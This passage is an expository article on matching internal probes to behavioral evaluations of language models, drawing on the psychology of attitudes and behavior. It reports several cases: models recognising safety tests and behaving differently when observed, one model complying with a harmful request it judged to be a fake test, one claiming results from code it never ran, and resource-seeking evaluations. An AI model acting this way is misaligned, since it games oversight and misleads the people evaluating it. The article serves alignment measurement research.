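# Matching internal probes to behavioral evaluations when measuring a language model's dispositions

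## Probes, behavioral evaluations and the gap between them

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers can use two methods to find out whether such a model tends to deceive its users or to seek power. A *behavioral evaluation* scores what the model says or does in test situations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, or just a direction, that researchers fit to the numbers inside the model to measure one property. The probe's score for one input, response or model is an *internal reading*.

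A probe and a behavioral evaluation often agree poorly, even when both are labeled as measuring "deceptiveness". Psychologists similarly found that people's attitudes predicted their conduct badly, and concluded that this was partly because the attitude questions and the observed acts concerned different things. Such a mismatch may also explain at least some of the disagreement in language models.

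### What a probe reads

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. In Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model that *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examined, the list has 4,096 entries. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that the list at the last token of a prompt matters most because it includes information from every earlier token and the model produces its next token from that list alone. A linear probe reads the list at the same position, possibly at an earlier layer, without changing the model.

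To train a probe, a researcher collects contrasting examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, runs the model on them, and stores the activations at one layer and one token position. The researcher then uses a standard statistical method to find the weights that best separate the two groups. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of the output, σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe must then work on examples it was not trained on. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) used a strict test of this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* Their logic problems had 30 structures, and they trained on 29 and tested on the one left out, once for each structure, so that a probe could not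 succeed by recognizing a familiar structure.

A shortcut that needs no training is to take the average activations over examples that show the trait and subtract the average over examples that do not. The difference is a *trait direction*. The reading for new activations is their dot product with this direction, computed by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products.

Suppose the list had three entries instead of thousands, with averages of (3, 1, 0) on deceptive answers and (1, 1, 1) on honest ones. The trait direction is then (2, 0, −1). A new answer with activations (2.5, 4, 0.5) gets 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 − 1 × 0.5 = 4.5. The average deceptive answer gets 6 and the average honest one gets 1, so the new answer falls on the deceptive side of the midpoint, 3.5. Setting b to −3.5 gives a probe score of σ(4.5 − 3.5) = σ(1), or about 0.73. The middle activation, 4, was the largest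 of the three but did not affect the score, because the two groups have the same average there. The score can be read as a probability of deception only if someone has checked that about 73% of the answers with that score are deceptive.

### What a behavioral evaluation scores

A *disposition* is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way under given conditions, and a claim about a disposition has to include those conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a model may likewise be disposed to grab resources even if no user has offered it any. An evaluator therefore has to create the conditions under which the tendency would show.

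Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with plain questions to measure self-interest, meaning whether a model uses opportunities to expand its own resources or access beyond what its task needs. Kaplan wrote 30 questions and had each one put in six wordings, for a total of 180 prompts. An AI judge sorted the answers by whether the model sought the extra resource, declined it, or hedged. Only declining counted as aligned, so the same answers would score better under a rule that did not penalize hedging.

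Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a much larger evaluation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the testing report published with the model, describes an AI investigator that works from about 1,450 written instructions, using each twice. The investigator sets up a scenario, often plays the user and invents the results of the model's actions, and holds many conversations with the model under test. AI graders then score the model's conduct on dozens of metrics, including deception of users, self-preservation and reckless use of tools. Anthropic reports the average over some 2,900 investigations on a scale that runs up to 10.

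It is uncertain how well such a score predicts behavior outside the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations. A claim that a model respects restrictions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the setting.

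### AUC, correlation and reliability

Researchers often use the *AUC* (also AUROC) when they compare probe readings with behavior. It is the probability that a score is higher for a random positive case than for a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only how well a score ranks cases, and it can be nearly perfect even when the model's answers are no better than chance. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to check 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by one edit. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

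A *correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two scores rise and fall together over a set of cases. (Spearman's version uses only the order of the cases.) Its meaning depends on what the cases are. When Kaplan trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice with a growing share of harmful content, the internal readings and the misconduct increased together. The cases there were versions of a model, so the result doesn't show whether the reading for a single answer would have predicted misconduct in that answer.

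*Reliability* is the share of a measure's variation that is not noise. Kaplan gives the hypothetical example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after an update. The rise may be noise, because models answer differently each time and judges make mistakes. To check, Kaplan proposes a null test, which draws two samples from the same unchanged model and measures how much they differ. Most of the noise turned out to come from the model's own variability, so asking more questions would help more than finding a better judge.

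Measurement noise pulls correlations toward zero. In classical test theory, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a probe's readings have a reliability of 0.8, a behavioral score has a reliability of 0.5, and the quantities they measure correlate at 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.38.

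### Decoding a property and using it

A probe that decodes a property shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may have learned the task itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, in which researchers assign random labels to words and train a probe to predict them. If the probe also does well on the random labels, its success may come from memorizing words.

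Testing whether a model uses a direction requires removing it, or pushing the activations along it, and checking whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ran this kind of test on a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, and ranked the features separately by how closely they lined up with the probe and by how strongly the model's behavior depended on them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the features common to both flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features used only by the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features, and mostly changed the probe's reading.

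The size of the gap depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a concept to its parent category and found them readable in all four models it tested. They also steered word predictions fairly well in two Llama models, but often had little effect in Qwen3 14B.

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* describes decodability as necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. The claim of necessity seems too strong if "decodable" means "easily decodable by a linear probe". *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects and found that parts of the middle layers influenced the count even though a probe could barely read it there. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the same image regions, but altering them had little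 effect. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the property.

A feature that the model does not use can still help predict its behavior, just as a barometer helps predict rain without causing it. But the correlation may break as soon as the setting changes, and a safety test usually has to apply to new settings.

### A reading without much behavior: Claude Sonnet 5

The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 shows the puzzle in a current model. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could tell its behavioral audit from real use, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. To measure this, Anthropic built three trait directions. The first was the difference in activations between two prompts, one describing an AI being tested in a simulated conversation and the other an AI having a conversation. The other two came from larger sets of prompts,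 about monitored outputs and about agents that behave differently when observed. For each transcript, Anthropic sampled 300 tokens from the model's turns, took the highest score on each direction and averaged the three. It then computed the AUC to measure how well this average separated audit transcripts from real ones.

The readings separated fully synthetic conversations from real use. For scenarios that Anthropic derived from real coding sessions or ran in a real coding environment, the separation was less clear and depended on the metric. The model verbalized suspicion that it was being tested in about 6% of audit transcripts. Internally, it apparently represents many of the tests as tests, but Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" from this awareness.

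Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from a different tool, a second network that translates activations into sentences. The same kind of internal state accompanied opposite behavior. In some transcripts, the sentences described the situation as an evaluation, and the model behaved well without mentioning this. In others, they described a fake environment that tested whether the model would refuse, and the model complied with the harmful request. These cases came mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they show that such combinations occur but not how often.

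By November 2026, the share of audit transcripts with a high internal score for evaluation awareness had reached 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the newest card gives neither the direction nor the size of the resulting change in behavior. The objection is fair, because Anthropic has run such a test before. The card for the older Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the internal representations of being evaluated modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, above all cooperation with misuse, so the representations affected behavior at least in that model.

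### Four explanations of a weak link

Four things could produce a strong internal reading beside weak behavioral effects, and the Sonnet 5 case is open to every one of them.

The measures may be mismatched. A measure's *specification* is a statement of the target, action, context and time it is about, and a *mismatch* is a difference between the specifications of the probe and the behavioral evaluation. Sonnet 5's probe readings concern whether the model recognizes a test, while the audit concerns fraud, flattery, sabotage and much else. Recognizing a test is not a tendency to do any of these things, so the readings should not be expected to predict the audit results closely. The level of detail differs too, since the probe reading is a peak over 300 tokens and the audit result is an average over thousands of investigations. If mismatch explains the disagreement, agreement should improve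 once both measures concern the same act in the same setting.

One of the measures may also be noisy. A maximum over sampled tokens can depend on a single unusual token, and a direction from one pair of prompts reflects the quirks of their wording. Longer and repeated measurement would then raise the agreement without changing what is measured. The formula above limits how much noise can explain. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.32, which is still weak.

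The probe may also not measure what it is named for. Synthetic transcripts could differ from real ones in style, and a direction labeled "testing" might respond to the style. Villuri and colleagues found a case of this kind in earlier work on whether models "know" that their answers are wrong. When models write free answers, ten simple features of the visible text did as well as probes on the activations or better, and rough labels of correctness created a probe signal that survived transfer to new material. The fitting method can mislead as well. *Pretty Linear Liars* tests probes for a named person's birth year, a property for which earlier work had already found a direction that steers the model, so if a probe fails to steer, the probe must be at fault. It finds that probes without regularization (a penalty on large weights) favor features that fail under intervention.

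The last possibility is a *dissociation*, in which both measures are sound and matched but the model's behavior differs from what it represents. *Causal Tongue-Tie* reports models that encode which of two things causes the other but don't express it in their yes-or-no answers. Kaplan found a model whose reasoning before answering kept a learned change out of its answers. In one coding session, Claude Mythos 5.1 had no means of running code but wrote that one strategy had won "in my runs", while the readout of its activations described an invented experiment. This explanation matters most for safety, because a behavioral test alone would miss what the model represents. It is also the easiest to claim too early, because mismatched measures, noise and a mislabeled probe all produce the same result, a high probe reading without the corresponding behavior.

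## What attitude research found about matching measures to behavior

In the 1930s, social psychologists found a similar gap between measured attitudes and behavior. To them, an *attitude* is a person's favorable or unfavorable evaluation of something, such as a church, an ethnic group or the idea of giving blood. Most early researchers assumed that attitudes guide behavior. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, by Icek Ajzen, Martin Fishbein and colleagues, describes how the field lost confidence in that assumption and then partly regained it. Ajzen and Fishbein proposed the matching explanation themselves, so their evidence for it deserves close scrutiny.

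### A hotel tour, a cheating test and a pessimistic review

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Asians was common. One of the 251 hotels, restaurants and other establishments they visited turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to these places and asked whether they would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

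LaPiere's 1934 report became the standard example of people saying one thing and doing another, but it may not show that any individual did so. Dillehay objected in 1973 that the person who served the couple may not have been the person who answered the letter. A clerk might accept guests whom the owner would refuse, without either being inconsistent. A 2012 replication by Howerton, Meltzer and Olson has a similar weakness. They emailed bed-and-breakfasts about a honeymoon booking, and men in same-gender relationships were refused or ignored more often than men in heterosexual ones. When they phoned a different sample of establishments, every one accepted every caller. Because the samples were different, the results don't show that any one establishment was inconsistent.

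Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, think that most readers misunderstood LaPiere. On their reading, a "true attitude" is a tendency to act in a certain way, and the discrepancy was between that tendency and the answers to a questionnaire. If they are right, the questionnaire didn't measure the attitude it was supposed to measure, and the study is no evidence that dispositions are weak.

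Dillehay's objection doesn't apply to Corey's 1937 study, because the same students supplied both measures. Corey measured their attitudes toward cheating at the start of the semester and later let them score their own tests, which gave them several chances to cheat. According to Armitage and Christian, Corey's attitude scale was established and reliable, yet it correlated with cheating at only 0.02. Noise in the attitude measure is therefore a poor explanation. Mismatch is a better one, since disapproving of cheating is different from resisting it on a particular test in a particular course. But *Classroom Cheating* (1971) gave 193 undergraduates three chances to cheat in much the same way and found their attitudes largely consistent with their behavior. If mismatch alone explained Corey's low correlation, it should probably have weakened the relationship in the 1971 study too.

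By the late 1960s researchers had published at least 45 studies that compared stated attitudes with observed acts. Wicker reviewed these studies in 1969 and found that the correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. At a correlation of 0.30, attitudes account for 9% of the variation in behavior. Wicker saw little evidence that people have stable underlying attitudes that shape both what they say and what they do. Kelman objected that the review relied on experiments and neglected surveys, where the link was much stronger, but most social psychologists accepted that they had a serious problem.

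Some of the behaviors these studies measured now look like odd choices. Himelstein and Moore measured white participants' attitudes toward African Americans, then had each participant watch a black or a white person sign, or refuse to sign, a petition for longer library hours. They recorded whether the participant signed. Participants who wanted longer hours had a reason to sign regardless of what they thought of the person ahead of them.

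### Target, action, context and time

Ajzen and Fishbein argued that researchers had asked about one thing and observed another. An act involves an *action* directed at a *target*, in some *context* and at some *time*. An attitude question can specify all four elements or leave some open. According to the *principle of compatibility*, measures of an attitude and a behavior should correlate highly to the extent that they involve the same four elements at the same level of generality.

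A person might enroll in a continuing education course at the local community college the next time the college offers one. A survey question about how the person feels about continuing education specifies only the target of that behavior. Asking about enrolling in a course adds the action, and asking about enrolling in one at the local college adds the context. Only a question about enrolling there at the next opportunity also specifies the time, and so matches the behavior in all four elements.

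A question should be only as specific as the behavior it is meant to predict. Suppose a researcher counts everyone who enrolls at any college within the next twelve months. Someone who dislikes the local college may still enroll at another, so a researcher who asks only about the local college would miss some of the people who enroll. Asking about enrolling anywhere in that period would catch them. Similarly, a general attitude can predict a person's overall behavior across many acts even if it predicts each single act badly.

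General attitude questions usually specify only a target, such as "African Americans." An observed behavior, such as signing a petition in front of a particular stranger on a particular afternoon, also has an action, a context and a time. On this account, the low correlations in Wicker's review are weak evidence about whether attitudes guide behavior, because most of the studies never measured an attitude toward the act they observed.

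### How much matching helps

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, tested the idea against the published studies. They found strong relations between attitude and behavior only where the measures matched in at least target and action. Across studies, the degree of match correlated at 0.83 with the strength of the relation.

The 0.83 is a correlation across studies, meaning that studies with better-matched measures tended to find stronger correlations between attitudes and behavior. It does not mean that matched attitudes predict behavior at 0.83. It also can't isolate the effect of matching, because the studies differed in many other ways. Ostrom, for example, used general attitudes toward the church to predict acts such as attending services and giving money, and the median correlation was 0.19. Kothandapani used attitudes toward using birth control to predict contraceptive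 use, and the median was 0.68. The second study was better matched, but using contraception is also a different kind of decision from going to church.

A fairer test varies the matching and keeps the rest of the study the same. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled 88 studies and found a mean correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behavior. In the eight studies that made the direct comparison, attitudes toward the act itself correlated with the act at 0.54, and general attitudes toward its object correlated with it at 0.13. Squaring these correlations shows that attitudes toward the act explained 29% of the variation in behavior, and general attitudes just under 2%. This is the best evidence for the principle, but about 70% of the variation remains unexplained after matching, some of it noise.

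Davidson and Jaccard's 1979 study of birth control shows that even a partial match between the attitude measured and the behavior can help. According to Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior*, women's attitudes toward birth control in general did not relate to whether they took the pill, but their attitudes toward the pill itself, and toward taking it, did. A woman who approves of birth control may use another method or want a child. Asking about the pill removes the first complication, even if the question doesn't mention taking it.

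### The interval between the measures

The principle involves both any period a question names, such as the next twelve months, and the day the researcher asks it. If people change their minds between that day and the act, even a perfectly worded question will predict their behavior badly.

In *Temporal Instability as a Moderator of the Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, Schwartz (1978) tested this on students in Jerusalem. The students reported on a questionnaire how much moral obligation they would feel if an institute for the blind asked them to read to blind pupils a few times a week. Months later, the director of a real institute for the blind sent them a letter making the same request. Schwartz scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 4 for a regular weekly commitment. The questionnaire had a different sponsor and consisted mostly of unrelated items, so few students probably connected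 the two.

Attitude and response correlated at 0.47 among 51 students who had answered the questionnaire three months before the letter, and at 0.13 among 59 who had answered it six months before. With groups this small, the difference is borderline on a standard test (z of about 1.9). Another 141 students answered at both times, and their correlations were 0.26 at three months and 0.13 at six. That gap is in the same direction but much smaller, so the often-quoted contrast of 0.47 against 0.13 probably overstates the effect of the delay.

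Noise alone could make two rounds of answers differ, so Schwartz checked whether the students had really changed their minds. For an index of seven questions about altruistic acts, the two rounds correlated at 0.65, with estimated reliabilities of 0.77 and 0.82. Correcting for noise with the formula from classical test theory raises the correlation to about 0.82. If nobody had changed their mind, the corrected correlation would be close to 1, and Schwartz found it significantly lower.

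Attitude toward the tutoring predicted volunteering at 0.47 among students whose general altruistic attitudes had stayed stable, and at −0.03 among those whose attitudes had shifted most. The stability of their answers about the tutoring itself made no such difference. Schwartz suggests that people seldom store an opinion about a specific act and instead construct one from their broader values when asked. If so, a specific question predicts behavior best, but only while the general disposition behind it stays stable.

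Later work on stated intentions found the same decline with time. In one reanalysis that Ajzen and colleagues cite, the correlation between intentions and behavior was 0.60 after a month and 0.12 after a year. A review of a wider range of behaviors found a smaller drop, from 0.65 for intervals under a day to 0.40 for a year or more.

### Measures that bypass self-report

When attitudes failed to predict behavior, many psychologists suspected that people were adjusting their answers to look good. Researchers therefore tried measures that people could not easily control. They recorded palm sweat, heart rate and pupil size, and they disguised the purpose of their questionnaires. Many of the bodily measures detected arousal rather than approval or disapproval. In the few studies that compared disguised and undisguised questions, the undisguised ones predicted behavior better.

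Modern *implicit measures* infer an attitude from how people perform a task rather than from what they say about themselves, which makes them the nearest human counterpart of a probe. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which participants sort words and pictures with two keys. In one round, young faces share a key with good words, and elderly faces share the other key with bad words. Another round reverses the pairing. Researchers treat faster sorting in the first round as a sign that the participant associates youth with good things.

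*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) pooled 122 research reports. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.27 with behavior, judgments and physiological responses, compared with 0.36 for parallel self-reports. Self-reports did worse on socially sensitive topics, where people have the most reason to misreport their attitudes. In 2013, Oswald and colleagues looked only at race and ethnicity and found a correlation of 0.14 for the IAT. Greenwald (2015) attributes most of the difference to the choice of correlations. The earlier analysis included only pairs of measures that its authors expected to correlate positively, while the later one included many pairs with no theoretical reason to expect a correlation. The difference looks like an effect of matching, although choosing pairs by expectation can also make a test seem more predictive than it is.

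*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these analyses, was designed to measure the effect of matching. It covered 217 reports with 36,071 participants. Average correlations between implicit measures and behavior were about 0.09 to 0.10 in the laboratory, in the field and online. Individual correlations varied so much that the result of a new study could be expected to fall anywhere from −0.14 to 0.32. The analysis included some very poor matches, such as a test of racial attitudes paired with tobacco use.

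Coders rated how well each implicit measure corresponded to the behavior. The predicted correlation between the two rose from 0.05 for poorly matched pairs to 0.14 for well matched ones. But the coders knew the studies' results, and when another coder rated correspondence without knowing them, the effect shrank to about a third of its size and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This blind coder's ratings did clearly predict how well self-reports correlated with behavior, so the coder could evidently recognize a good match. That makes the weak result for implicit measures harder to dismiss, though a small effect is still possible.

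Kurdi and colleagues also report a much larger contrast. The mean correlation was 0.37 in studies that scored high on five design features and 0.02 in studies that scored low. Correspondence was only one of the five, and the two groups contained 13 and 6 cases. Another feature was whether the abstract presented the link with behavior as the study's main focus, and Kurdi and colleagues concede that researchers may have written the abstract that way after finding a link. The median sample in the whole literature was 40 people, too few to detect a correlation below 0.43 reliably. For implicit measures, then, better-matched studies tended to find stronger correlations, but nobody has shown that the matching was the cause.

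Scoring the measure and the behavior in the same way did seem to matter. The IAT always compares two groups. It correlated at 0.13 to 0.15 with behavior that researchers also scored as a comparison, such as donations to a white student group versus donations to a black one, and at 0.05 with behavior toward the non-stigmatized group alone.

Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008) found that the form of a task can greatly change how well two measures agree. Participants saw a black or white face together with a Chinese character. Rating the character gave an implicit measure of racial attitude, and rating the person gave an explicit one. These two measures correlated at 0.64, while the implicit one correlated with ordinary questionnaires at only about 0.25. Ajzen and colleagues take this as support for compatibility, but the correlations are between attitude measures and don't show whether either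 measure predicts behavior. Two tasks that look the same can also share the same distortions.

### Is a well-matched question trivial?

Perfect compatibility between an attitude measure and a behavior can make prediction seem too easy. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they favor enrolling in a particular course at a particular college next term, then checks whether they enroll. The question describes almost exactly the behavior being predicted, so a critic could say that the compatibility principle merely advises researchers to ask people what they are going to do.

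Some of the evidence supports the critic. Kraus found higher correlations in studies where people reported their own behavior, so part of the agreement may come from people giving consistent answers to two similar questions. Small changes in question format also affect the correlation. Courneya and McAuley asked people how likely they were to exercise in the next four weeks and how many times they intended to. The intended counts correlated more strongly with later exercise than the likelihood answers did (0.60 versus 0.44), apparently because the researchers also measured exercise as a count.

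Even well-matched questions fall well short of predicting behavior perfectly, so matching isn't trivial. Terry and O'Leary asked people about exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, over the next fortnight. Two weeks later they asked whether people had done exactly that, and the correlation was 0.53. The prediction also doesn't depend on people repeating past behavior. Schwartz's students had never tutored blind children, so they couldn't infer their attitude from a habit, and the behavior measured was a written commitment to a real institute. Manstead and colleagues asked pregnant women about breastfeeding and bottle-feeding, and the women's attitudes correlated at 0.67 with how they fed their babies in the first six weeks after birth.

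The objection is stronger against matching as an *explanation*. Learning that people enrolled because they favored enrolling explains very little, and it doesn't help predict whether they will vote or give blood. A researcher who measures a specific attitude instead of a general one can predict one act more accurately, but loses the broad claim that made the attitude interesting. That is a real loss for someone who wants to know whether a person or a model is honest.

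### People who break a stated intention

Ajzen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inconsistency between attitudes and behavior that early researchers treated as the same. In Himelstein and Moore's study, a general attitude failed to predict a specific act. In LaPiere's, establishments said they would refuse Chinese guests and then served them. Ajzen and colleagues call the second kind *literal inconsistency*, because the stated intention and the act concern the same behavior.

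Literal inconsistency, where people don't act as they said they would, is common even in well-designed studies. Poor compatibility can't explain it there, because the two measures already match. Linn asked white female students whether they would release photographs of themselves with a black man for various purposes related to race relations. Those who were unwilling later signed very few releases, but only about half of those who had been highly willing followed through. Studies of condom use, cancer screening and exercise show the same asymmetry. People who don't intend to do these things rarely do them, but between 26% and 57% of people who intend to do them don't follow through.

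Any two measures differ in some way, so a defender of the principle who looks for a mismatch only after a weak result will always find one. LaPiere's letter, for example, was about "members of the Chinese race", while the staff met two particular people accompanied by an American, which is a genuine difference. The principle can fail a test only if the researcher fixes the four elements in advance, and preferably has somebody judge the match without seeing the results.

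Other causes better explain why people fail to act on their intentions. Campbell proposed in 1963 that refusing a couple to their faces takes more prejudice than refusing them by letter. Situations also constrain people. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) pooled 797 studies and found that social pressure and difficulty weaken the link between attitudes and behavior, even when the attitude is toward performing the act. People also forget to act. In 94 samples, asking people to decide when, where and how they would act had a medium-to-large effect on whether they reached their goals. This effect is separate from compatibility because adding a context and a time changes the person's plan, while compatibility concerns the researcher's question.

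Habit is another cause. *Habit and intention in everyday life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998) argues that well-practiced acts become automatic in a constant setting, so how often people did something in the past predicts what they will do next, whatever they intend. Ajzen and colleagues reply that past behavior does not explain present behavior, and that part of its apparent power comes from mismatched scales. Courneya and McAuley's data give each side some support. Past and later exercise correlated at 0.62. Controlling for the likelihood answers reduced this only to 0.55, while controlling for the better-matched counts reduced it to 0.34, so matching removed a good part of the direct effect of past behavior but left a sizable part.

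### What carries over to a probe

The principle's basic requirement applies to any two measures, including a probe and a behavioral evaluation. Each has a target, an action, a context and a time, or leaves some of them open, and there is no special reason to expect a reading that fixes only a target to predict a particular act. Dillehay's objection also applies when a probe reading comes from one version of a model and a behavioral score from another, because the two come from different respondents. The same may be true if the two tests use different system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation). Like an IAT score, a trait direction is a relative measure, so it may agree better with behavior in which the model chooses between the two alternatives that the direction contrasts.

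Attitudes were plausible predictors of behavior because an attitude is an evaluation, and favoring an act is a reason to perform it. The analogy to probes is weaker here, because a probe reading need not be for or against anything. A model may represent deception because it is about to deceive, because it has detected that the user is lying, or because it is summarizing a spy novel. In the transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.1, an internal representation of being tested accompanied both good behavior and compliance with a harmful request. Matching the probe to the behavioral evaluation on all four elements would not turn such a reading into a preference.

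One of the oldest explanations for the gap between people's stated attitudes and their behavior is that people answer to please the researcher. This doesn't apply to a probe, because a probe is not a self-report. A psychologist can make a question more specific by adding words such as "at the local college", but a probe has no wording. What it measures depends on the contrasting examples the researcher used to train it and the input on which the researcher reads it, and neither necessarily matches the probe's label. People also sometimes fail to act on intentions they have stated. The counterpart in a language model involves its self-reports, and probes have no direct equivalent.

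The timescale also differs. Schwartz's students changed their minds over months, while a language model's weights, the fixed numbers learned in training, stay the same between updates and its activations are computed anew at every token. The relevant interval may therefore be the number of tokens between the researcher's reading and the model's action. Nobody should expect the human figures to reappear either, because Kraus's 0.54 describes differences between people, while a probe study may compare single answers or successive versions of one model.

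The triviality objection is more serious for probes than for questionnaires. A probe that reads the last token's final-layer activations, just before the model answers, could predict almost any one-token answer by decoding the output slightly early. Such a probe would match the behavior in all four elements but reveal nothing about a disposition. Measures of human attitudes never come that close to the act, so psychologists didn't need a rule limiting how close a measure could be.

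## Whether matching helps language models' self-reports predict behavior

The closest test of the compatibility principle on language models uses questionnaires instead of probes. Researchers ask a model about its tendencies or intentions, then compare its answers, called *self-reports*, with its behavior in a task. Because self-reports are model outputs, they provide little evidence about the model's activations. But researchers can easily reword the questions to match a behavior more or less closely and test whether a closer match improves prediction.

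### Broad traits and specific acts

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models a self-regulation questionnaire and the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire that scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion). For most of the links between questionnaire scores and task behavior, the paper took an expected direction from research on people. Agreeable people, for example, tend to conform more.

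About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, where chance would give 50%. This near-even split shows that the scores don't relate to behavior as they do in people. They may still carry some information about it, since chance alone should make only about 5% of links significant. Han and colleagues also told models to adopt an agreeable persona, which sharply raised their agreeableness scores but hardly changed their sycophancy.

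The result is open to the same objection as the early attitude studies. An item about being helpful and unselfish describes no particular act, while the sycophancy task measures whether a model changes its verdict on a moral dilemma. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behavior above 0.20. The setting also differed, because the models answered the questionnaire in one conversation and did the task in another.

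### A test that varies the match

Several of the same researchers then directly varied how closely the self-reports matched the behavioral tests. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models using broad or specific questions, shared or separate conversations, and two ways of making a model's answers vary.

The broad questions again covered the Big Five. The specific ones came from the theory of planned behavior, Ajzen's later account of how attitudes, social expectations and a sense of control shape a person's intention to act. These items named all four elements of the behavior. In one, the model rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it intended to follow a loss-averse strategy throughout the next 20 rounds of a card game. Each task had two possible strategies, such as loss-averse and gain-seeking play, and the model rated one of them before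 it began. The task included no instruction to act on the ratings.

In the card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to flip each round, under the rule that a loss card would wipe out the round's gains. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had it judge 52 moral dilemmas, then judge them again after the user suggested the opposite answer. To measure honesty, they asked it 30 factual questions and had it rate its confidence twice, the second time with its answer in view. The fourth task was a text version of the IAT, in which the model assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups. The first three tasks count as voluntary behavior. The researchers included the IAT as a contrast because the theory of planned behavior covers only acts under deliberate control.

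They computed each correlation within a single model. To vary the model's answers, they combined three temperatures (which control how random the output is), three random seeds and three very short system prompts. The model rated both policies under each of the 27 combinations, giving 54 observations. The behavioral score measured how closely the model followed the policy it had rated.

In a shared conversation, the specific questions correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average across the three voluntary tasks. For each of those tasks, the broad trait with the strongest correlation reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were significant, and only one of those had the expected sign.

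This comparison exaggerates the advantage of matching, because the broad scores had almost no reliable variation. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave a model the same questionnaire under the same settings in two conversations, the two openness scores correlated at 0.01. The correlations for the other four traits were at most 0.10, compared with 0.33 to 0.62 for the specific questions. Under classical test theory, a reliability of 0.01 limits a score's correlation with any lasting tendency to 0.10, however good the behavioral measure is. The researchers reply that the items of each trait scale agree well with one another, but this only shows consistency within a single conversation.

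Openness scores did become repeatable, at 0.61, when the models played different personas. Their correlation with risk-taking in a shared conversation then rose from 0.06 to 0.21, about as high as the correlation between broad traits and behavior in people. The rise was significant in only some of the statistical tests.

### Common cause or priming

A model's self-ratings and behavior can correlate within one conversation for two reasons. A stable property of the model, formed in training, may shape both (a *common cause*), or the questionnaire, still in the prompt when the model acts, may make its behavior more consistent with its ratings (*priming*). *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) recommended a fresh chat for every prompt because a model tends to keep its later choices consistent with a principle it endorsed earlier in the same chat.

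Separate conversations remove the priming but leave any common cause in place, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the tasks in new conversations with the same sampling settings. They also checked whether moving the tasks to separate conversations changed the ratings or the behavior.

| Task and type of question | Link with behavior, shared conversation | Link with behavior, separate conversations | Stability of ratings | Stability of behavior |
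|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

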